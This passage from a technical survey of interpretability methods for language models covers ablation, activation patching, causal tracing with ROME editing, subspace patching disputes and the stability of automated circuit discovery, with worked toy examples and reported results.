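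*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of damage spoofing, and proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. If a random replacement doesn't depend on the prompt, its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. So no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than this constant, and any extra damage from the other methods comes from the replacement itself. But researchers have to search for the constant separately for each component, it depends on the task and the data, and it could be a value that the component never produces.

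Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacements on a common scale. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a verdict. If a component's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

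A component's own value on a statement has a dose of 1, its value on the paired statement has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −5, far beyond the false statement's value. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +5, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. The average over many statements is close to the midpoint overall, but it can still be a large dose for a pair whose two values are close together.

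### Backups or counterweights

In each of the four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's lead for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gave these neurons different doses and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. If a unit is a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 units, it changed roughly in a straight line:

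$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope γ was negative for 52 units. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights because they push harder against the main neurons as the signal gets stronger. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in contributions at doses of −½ and ½, depending on the model.

They conclude that self-repair happens when components that already opposed the answer oppose it less. Gupta and colleagues' 410M model fits this account well, since most of its repair came from heads that were already subtracting. Their 1.4B model fits it less clearly. Stopping its main backup heads from reacting changed the fall in the lead from −0.03 to 0.35, and stopping the subtracting heads as well raised it only to 0.46. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the Mary and John task also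 behaved as counterweights. The other three did not follow a line, so the account may not cover every backup head. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights among them may not hold for other units or tasks.

How to read an ablation depends on which of the two accounts is right. Removing the head that adds 3 causes a drop of only 1. If a counterweight always subtracts 2 in response to the head, the head's net contribution is normally 1, and the direct effect overstates it. If a backup takes over only after the damage, the head normally contributes all 3, and ablation shows only that the model can make up 2 of the 3 when the head is removed. In either case, the drop of 1 describes the damaged network, and it doesn't show which account is right or what information the head was carrying.

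### Fitting scores to many random ablations

Single ablations also miss parts that can replace each other, as in the toy network, where either A or B is enough for an output of 1. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) deals with this by ablating many components together. Its method, COAR, repeatedly removes a random set of components and records the output on the same example. It then uses linear regression to find the scores that best predict these outputs:

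$$\text{output} \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{c\ \text{kept}} \theta_c$$

If each part of the toy network has an even chance of removal, the regression gives A and B scores of 0.5 each, with $\theta_0 = 0.25$. These scores are more informative than the two zeros from single ablations because they show that both parts matter. But the predicted outputs are 1.25 with both parts, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with none. Each is off by 0.25, because a sum of separate scores can't represent a network in which either part is enough.

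The scores also depend on how many components each run removes. If each part has only a 10% chance of removal, the other part is nearly always present to compensate, and both scores fall to 0.1. Someone comparing scores from two studies would have to check that both studies removed similar shares of the network.

The regression makes faithfulness easy to test, because researchers can keep some random ablations out of the fit and compare the predicted outputs with the real ones. This comparison is the agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues proposed. The validity condition is harder to meet, because removing many components at once takes the network far from its normal states. COAR does not address this problem and is meant only to predict what the ablations do. The regression can also take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small's 144 heads give 145 unknowns, so a plain regression needs at least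 145 ablated runs for every prompt.

### Layers that undo each other

Direct effects are also harder to interpret for whole layers, because neighbouring layers often cancel part of each other's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers' additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. At that cosine, if both additions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

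Patrawala and colleagues doubled the first layer's addition to test whether the second layer was reacting to it. The second layer then opposed the addition more strongly. It reversed some directions within the addition almost completely and reinforced others. A layer's direct effect on the logits may therefore include much that the next layer removes in every ordinary run. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so experience with its layers may not carry over to newer models.

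### Four ways to rank layers

The most common reason for ranking whole layers is to make a model smaller by removing the least important ones. Removing a layer means passing its input straight to the next layer, so it is a zero ablation of everything the layer adds. Four measures are in common use:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the direction of the stream before and after the layer. If they are nearly the same, the layer counts as unimportant.
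- **A Taylor score** uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would rise without the layer.
- **Perplexity** is a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Researchers remove the layer and see how much it rises.
- **Task accuracy** requires removing the layer and testing the model on questions.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argue for accuracy. If $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ the accuracy without layer $\ell$ and $r$ the accuracy of guessing, their score is

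$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\, 0)}{A - r}$$

For a model that falls from 80% to 47% accuracy on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, the score is 1 − 22/55 = 0.6. They also prove that a transformer with perfect accuracy can lose all of it when the layer that changes the residual stream least is removed. This can happen when later layers amplify that layer's very small change.

Similarly, layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, barely changes the direction of the stream, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine measure and the change in accuracy was moderate for Pythia (−0.46), weak for Mistral (−0.23) and very weak for OLMo (−0.15).

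Hinostroza and colleagues also used each measure to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, re-ranking the layers after every removal, and tested the remaining model on eight sets of questions. The second column of the table shows the results when they ranked the layers separately for each set, and the third shows the results when they made one ranking from a mixture of all eight.

| Measure | Accuracy, ranked for each task | Accuracy, one ranking | Average time |
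|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0% | 70.0% | – |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5% | 60.1% | 9 minutes |
| Taylor score | 52.4% | 56.1% | 10.4 hours |
| Perplexity | 54.9% | 47.1% | 4.6 hours |
| Task accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% | 4.6 hours |

Accuracy has an advantage in this comparison because it was used both to choose the layers and to judge the result, although the test questions were new. More surprisingly, perplexity did worse than cosine similarity, even though perplexity measures the effect of removing each layer and cosine similarity doesn't. How well a model predicts text seems to be a poor guide to how well it answers these questions.

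### Rankings that change with the task and the text

The measure used to choose which layers to remove has affected a conclusion about what layers do. Gromov and colleagues chose layers by cosine similarity and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks began to fall at once, while factual knowledge held up for longer. They inferred that reasoning needs all the layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by accuracy instead, LLaMA-3-8B still scored over 75% on HellaSwag, one of those reasoning tasks, with 22% of its layers removed, compared with 79% for the intact model.

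That is good evidence that HellaSwag doesn't need every layer, but it doesn't show which layers are unimportant in general, because the researchers chose the layers for that task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematical problems and about 1% on a set of programming problems. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised its accuracy on the mathematical problems by about 25% and lowered it on the programming problems by about 6%. When Hinostroza and colleagues ranked LLaMA-3-8B's layers using only C4, a collection of web text, average accuracy after removing a quarter of the model was 50.2%, compared with 65.0% when they ranked them using the mixture of tasks.

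Layer rankings can differ between passages of the same kind of text. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BUDDY*, ranked the layers of Llama2-7B by perplexity for individual Wikipedia passages. Layer 10's rank averaged 15 but ranged from 0, the most dispensable, to 26. As the text grew from 256 to 512 tokens, layer 14 went from fairly important to unimportant and back. Ranks can exaggerate such changes, because when many layers have nearly the same effect on perplexity, a small fluctuation can move one of them past a dozen others.

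Even measures that only compare the stream before and after a layer can disagree. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) tried several on the same ten Wikipedia passages. Cosine similarity compares each token's vector before and after the layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the kernel of similarities between all the tokens before the layer with the corresponding kernel after it.

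Removing the four layers selected using cosine similarity (24 to 27) from Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70.4% to 43.0%. Removing the four selected using CKA (24, 25, 26 and 31) reduced it to 5.8%, though the two sets differ by only one layer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two measures led to entirely different selections. Removing the CKA selection preserved general knowledge better (70.0% against 56.1%) but mathematics worse (26.3% against 35.9%). Sakajo and colleagues' own measures did best on Llama but gave mixed results on Qwen.

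A layer's importance also depends on which other layers remain. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer could make another more or less important, so single-layer scores can't predict the effect of removing several together. When they briefly trained the smaller models after removing 25% of the layers, the choice of layers hardly mattered. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, models scored 60.5% when the layers were picked by accuracy and 59.6% when they were picked by cosine similarity, and random choices were competitive with both. With half the layers removed, the choice mattered, and the scores were 42.2% for accuracy, 31.2% for cosine similarity and 20.5% for random choices.

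## Patching studies: swapping activations between two inputs

Removing a head or a layer removes everything it carried, so we can't tell from the damage which piece of information the model needed. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a component might carry the language of the text, the kind of fact needed to complete it, or the name of the landmark. Activation patching separates these by replacing the component's activation with its activation on a second prompt that differs in only one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where it handles the language.

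### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the output of every component.
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it "The Colosseum is in" and record its answer.
3. **Patched run.** Give it the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's output with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

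If L is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the component's score is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose L is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch recovers 6 of the 8 logits separating the clean and corrupted runs, so the score is 75%. Scores usually lie between 0 and 100%, but a component that works against the right answer can score below 0.

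This is a total effect, because later components can react to the patch. A variant called path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements of components A and B that look identical under ordinary patching: one where A affects the output only through B, and one where A affects the output directly and B just strengthens or weakens the signal.

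### Breaking the answer and restoring it

Researchers can also swap a corrupted value into the clean run. They call this noising, and they call swapping a clean value into the corrupted run denoising. Noising tests whether the answer depends on the clean value, and denoising tests whether the clean value is enough to bring the answer back. The two methods can give opposite results.

The toy network from the first section outputs 1 if A or B is on. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising A switches it off while B stays on, so the output doesn't change and A scores 0, as it did under ablation. Denoising A restores its clean value in the corrupted run, which takes the output from 0 to 1, so A scores 100%. B gets the same two scores. If the network needs both parts, the scores reverse, because noising either part takes the output to 0 and denoising only one leaves it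 there.

The scores therefore aren't shares of a total. In the either-or network, the denoising scores add up to 200% and the noising scores to 0. Researchers can tell which arrangement is present by running both tests, at least in a network this small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating backup heads as either-or parts, which would make denoising the better test for finding them.

Denoising can also miss components that the answer depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, but only the neuron can restore it when denoised alone, because its clean value already contains the result of all the clean computation before it. For the same reason, restoring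 the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer gives a score of 100% in any model and on any prompt, so that score doesn't show where the answer came from.

Researchers currently use both directions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers, often to train other models), uses noising by default. It takes the answer people preferred as the clean input and the one they rejected as the corrupted input, so every comparison in the data supplies a pair. However, the two answers may differ in length, tone and content at once, and patching then traces all of these differences together.

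### Noise or a matched word

Some studies corrupt the first prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words, instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in a matched landmark instead, the peak nearly disappeared. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a matched landmark.

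On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the matched replacement gave a more concentrated result than noise did. But on the Mary and John task, Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. The name-copying heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names in the prompt moved this attention to the other name, while noise left it divided, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

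This affected the patching scores. Restoring the steering heads, which tell the copying heads which name to avoid, recovered 104% of the lead after a name swap but only 49% after noise. An early head that helps the model notice the repeated name appeared harmful under noise. Heimersheim and Nanda add that if the noise is slightly weaker than in the best-known study, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves nothing to restore.

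The results also depend on which words the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching missed most of the copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Both results are correct, because patching can find only components that respond to whatever changed. The second "John" determines which of the first two names the network should copy, so changing it leaves the names available to copy the same.

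### Probabilities and logits

Many studies measure the change in the right answer's probability instead of the logit difference. Probabilities can't fall below zero, which makes harmful components hard to detect. In Zhang and Nanda's name-swap experiment, the corrupted run gave the original name a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant lowering the probability by at least 2.7 points. They detected both of the heads known to work against the right name when they used the logit difference, but missed one when they used probability, because it lowered the probability by only 2.2 points.

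The two measures can also disagree about helpful components. With only two possible answers, raising the probability of the right one from 0.01% to 1% increases the logit difference by about 4.6, as does raising it from 1% to 50%. A probability score attributes almost all of the combined effect to the second step. On factual prompts with matched words, the last subject token received 4.33 times the total score of the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Only the probability result would lead a reader to conclude that the processing happens mostly at one token.

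### Several layers at once

Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda compared the two, using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer scores for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively. One likely reason is that the layers do something together that none can do alone, as when a network needs both A and B. Another is that a window of clean outputs also blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter through the layers in between.

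When a window of adjacent layers is patched together, the score measures the effect of the whole window. Plotting that score at the window's middle layer can make that layer look decisive even when its own score is small. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, using matched words where possible, and measuring the logit difference.

### Averages in a model that writes formulas

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reached a different recommendation for a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data points. They searched for the components that make the model write a particular operation, such as a sine or a sum. A search kept as few components as possible, replaced the rest, and checked that the model still wrote the operation. The replacement was either each component's average over 1,000 formulas (mean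 patching) or its activity on versions of the same formula with other operations.

For addition and multiplication, mean patching returned circuits with no components. These operations are so common in the data that the model writes them by default, and it still produced the right symbol when every component was replaced by its average. The empty circuit therefore meets the usual standard of sufficiency, but only because the default output happens to be correct. This problem would have been easy to miss if the search had returned two or three components instead of none.

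Replacements from similar inputs caused the opposite problem: they left much of the behaviour intact, which makes it hard to tell which components support it. When van Breda and Acar replaced every component's activity on a sine formula with its activity on the matching cosine formula, sine remained among the model's top three choices 70% of the time. When they used average activity instead, this figure fell to 0%.

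The settings also changed the size of the circuits. Circuits for the logarithm ranged from 47 to 84 components, depending on the replacement and on whether the search measured accuracy or logits. Of 28 circuits, 13 met all three criteria: the circuit was enough to produce the operation, the model failed without it, and no component in it was redundant. Van Breda and Acar recommend mean patching because its circuits passed more often and were smaller. Small size is a weak argument, since an average can supply part of the answer and make the circuit look smaller than it is. Their more useful lesson is to replace everything first and check that the behaviour disappears.

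Bayat Makou and colleagues also count the corruption method among the choices that can change the circuit, much as rescaling the kernels can change the weights in MKL.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to investigate where a language model stores facts. For prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the clean residual stream one token and layer at a time.

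Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in the final layers recovered much of this loss, as expected so close to the output. Restoring it at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

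Meng and colleagues then restored early states while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not cause the same change. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

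The experiments corrupted inputs with noise, measured effects by probability and restored windows of several MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda later found that all of these choices could sharpen the peak. Meng and colleagues report that the results held under different noise settings. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the method, notes that restoring ten layers together can't single out one layer, and that the sharpness of the peak varies a lot between prompts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on 501 facts in GPT-J and found a similar overall pattern.

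To test the location, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME. It treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a vector $k$, representing the subject, into a vector $v$, representing what the model recalls about it. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that the subject leads to a new, false answer:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad W'k = v_{\text{new}}$$

The editing method chooses the vectors $a$ and $b$ to disturb the matrix's other memories as little as possible. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. Edits at the 18th layer, within the region that tracing had identified, carried over best to new wordings. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored in that region.

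### Does the location predict where editing works?

Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that existing methods edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at layers where its trace is strong.

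The tracing score barely predicted how well an edit would work. Success was measured by how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. The tracing score alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero.

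ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

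Tracing did best on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing depends on where a change can override that information, so they don't conclude that the traces are wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. That conjecture helps explain why editing works at so many layers, but it also weakens Meng and colleagues' test, because if it is true, a successful edit at layer 18 is little evidence that the fact was stored there before.

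The result rules out weight editing as a way of checking attributions in general, although it is a popular one. A denoising score predicts the effect of restoring an activation, so restoring activations on new prompts would test it. Rewriting a weight matrix is a different intervention, and its success or failure is only weak evidence about the score's accuracy.

The same assumption has since spread to unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted content from a trained model. Some methods first locate the parameters that seem to hold the content and change only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) judged that it was still uncertain how effective these methods are, because earlier studies had not thoroughly tested whether the methods remove the target content while preserving other knowledge.

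### Patching one direction inside a layer

A whole layer is a coarse unit, and a feature such as "the repeated name came first" may correspond to a pattern across many of its units. Researchers represent such a pattern as a direction, a vector $v$ of length 1, and patch only the activity along it. If $h$ is the layer's activity on the current prompt and $h'$ its activity on the other prompt, the patched activity is

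$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a direction can have a convincing effect even when the model doesn't use that direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

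Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit. The first unit's activity differs between the inputs, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the second unit, which can affect the output but normally doesn't. Patching either of these units alone leaves the output at 1.

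Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first. If a patch transfers the information about position, the model should switch to the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to find the direction whose patch best produced this switch, first in the MLP of layer 8 and then separately in the residual stream just after it. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average.

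| What the patch replaced | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

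The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect on later computation. Much of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Patching the whole MLP, which should transfer all its information about position, slightly favored the correct name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests.

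### The reply, and what is left of the dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to the third unit, which both sides regard as the right answer. After they remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

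This figure depends on whether the vector that remains after removing that part is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues leave it at its shorter length. They say that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but in this network rescaling brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction then passes the test too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

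The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues note that the learned MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that removes nearly half of the lead is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. If the right name has a typical lead of 3.5 logits, a 46.7% fall still leaves it 1.9 logits ahead.

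Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got almost the same results. Patching in the MLP switched about 4% of answers, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Both groups thus agree that the MLP carries little or no usable information about position. They disagree about what to call a direction that can still change the output. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's geometry that is worth discovering. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all these layers take part in the computation.

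Someone who wants to control the model may not care about the difference, because the patch works. It matters for attribution, because a high score for the direction would suggest that the MLP helped produce the original answer, and patching the whole MLP shows that it didn't. Comparing the two patches takes little compute and catches this case. If patching part of a layer has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none, that is reason enough not to report that the layer holds the information. It doesn't prove an illusion, because two real signals in the layer could also cancel.

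Makelov and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why editing works in the wrong layers. A ROME edit adds $a$ to the MLP's output in proportion to $b \cdot h$, much as a patch adds an output in proportion to the activity along a direction. They found directions that closely matched the effect of ROME edits in a range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers. When they removed the parts of these directions that can't affect the output, the measure of editing success fell below 0.001. An edit can thus take information about the subject that is present in the MLP but normally unused, and connect it to a new answer, whether or not the layer stored the old one.

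Wu and colleagues criticise a related experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always returns the other prompt's answer would pass this test, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work for new facts. The objection is fair, but the comparison with ROME doesn't rely on those directions.

### What one pair can establish

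If restoring a component's value from the Eiffel Tower prompt turns "Rome" back into "Paris", then that value is enough to change the answer when everything else comes from the Colosseum prompt. This is a causal result that neither a learned layer weight nor a direct effect provides. The experiment establishes it only for this pair of prompts, this replacement and this measure.

This swap doesn't show whether the model needs the component; testing that requires the opposite swap. It also can't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country. A component with a score of zero may therefore still be essential to both answers.

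A restored answer also doesn't prove that the model normally reaches it the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, warns that an activation from the clean input may not be compatible with the rest of the corrupted run. It calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

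Heimersheim and Nanda propose a similar check for a finished circuit. The researcher chooses prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupts every component outside the circuit at once, and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient on a wide range of prompts, but they don't claim that a circuit that passes is the smallest one.

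## Repeating circuit discovery on new samples, prompts and settings

Testing a finished circuit can't show whether a second search on slightly different prompts would find the same one. Researchers now automate these searches and so can repeat them, as Rätsch and colleagues repeated multiple kernel learning on resampled DNA sequences.

### Score, average and cut

Most automatic methods work like this:

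1. Collect pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, as for activation patching.
2. For each pair, score every connection by how much the output changes when that connection alone carries its corrupted value.
3. Average each connection's scores over all the pairs.
4. Keep the connections with the largest averages, ignoring the sign, and drop any that no longer lie on a path from input to output.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. According to Méloux and colleagues, computing an exact score for each connection takes two runs of the model per prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Most studies therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which takes far less computation.

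### Three estimates of the same change

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compare three such estimates. Let $M$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference, and let $a$ be one of the numbers that a connection carries. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt $x_0$ to the clean prompt $x_1$, this number moves from $a(x_0)$ to $a(x_1)$. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies that movement by the gradient at one end:

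$$\text{EAP} = \big(a(x_1) - a(x_0)\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x_0}$$

EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which means averaging the gradient along the straight line $x(\alpha) = x_0 + \alpha(x_1 - x_0)$:

$$\text{IG} = \big(a(x_1) - a(x_0)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)} d\alpha$$

Conductance gives each gradient a weight equal to how far $a$ moves at that point on the line:

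$$\text{conductance} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

A connection's score is the sum over all the numbers it carries.

Suppose $x$ moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. Branch one is $y^2$ with $y = x^3$, and branch two is $0.8x$. The true changes are 1 and 0.8, so branch one should rank higher. EAP, integrated gradients and conductance all correctly give branch two 0.8. For branch one, EAP gives 0 if it takes the gradient at $x = 0$ and 2 if it takes it at $x = 1$. Integrated gradients gives $\int_0^1 2x^3\,dx = 0.5$, which wrongly ranks it below branch two. Conductance gives $\int_0^1 2x^3 \cdot 3x^2\,dx = 1$, which is correct.

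Integrated gradients goes wrong because $y$ hardly changes at first. Halfway along the line, $y$ has covered only an eighth of its range, but the small gradients up to that point still get half the weight in the average.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance equals the true change for every branch whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. In practice, they must approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With eight steps, each using the gradient at its start, branch one would score only 0.78 and still rank second. With the 200 steps they used, it would score 0.99.

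A sum of branches is an easy case, though. The toy network that needs only one of A and B isn't a sum. A smooth version of it is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ both move from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). EAP gives each part 0 if it takes the gradient at the clean end and 1 if it takes it at the corrupted end, the same contradiction that noising and denoising produce. Integrated gradients and conductance both give each part 0.5. These scores add up to the true change of 1, but two parts would get the same scores if each supplied half of the output and neither could replace the other.

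### How much the scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task and on a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was typically about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. So part of the variation is real, because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others, and EAP's gradient estimate adds noise.

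Circuits can be stable despite this spread. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean, which is accurate enough to tell a strong connection from a weak one. But many connections near the cutoff can have nearly the same average, so a small error can change which of them are included in the circuit.

### New samples and new wordings

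To measure how much the circuits themselves change, Méloux and colleagues reran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, on new datasets from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and added a third task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 for resampling, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections, and 0.80 means they share about 89%.

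These averages aren't quite comparable because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb task, where the circuits were unusually stable. The table gives the index for the combinations with results from all three tests.

| Model | Task | Resampled | New datasets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
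| Llama-3.2-1B | Years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

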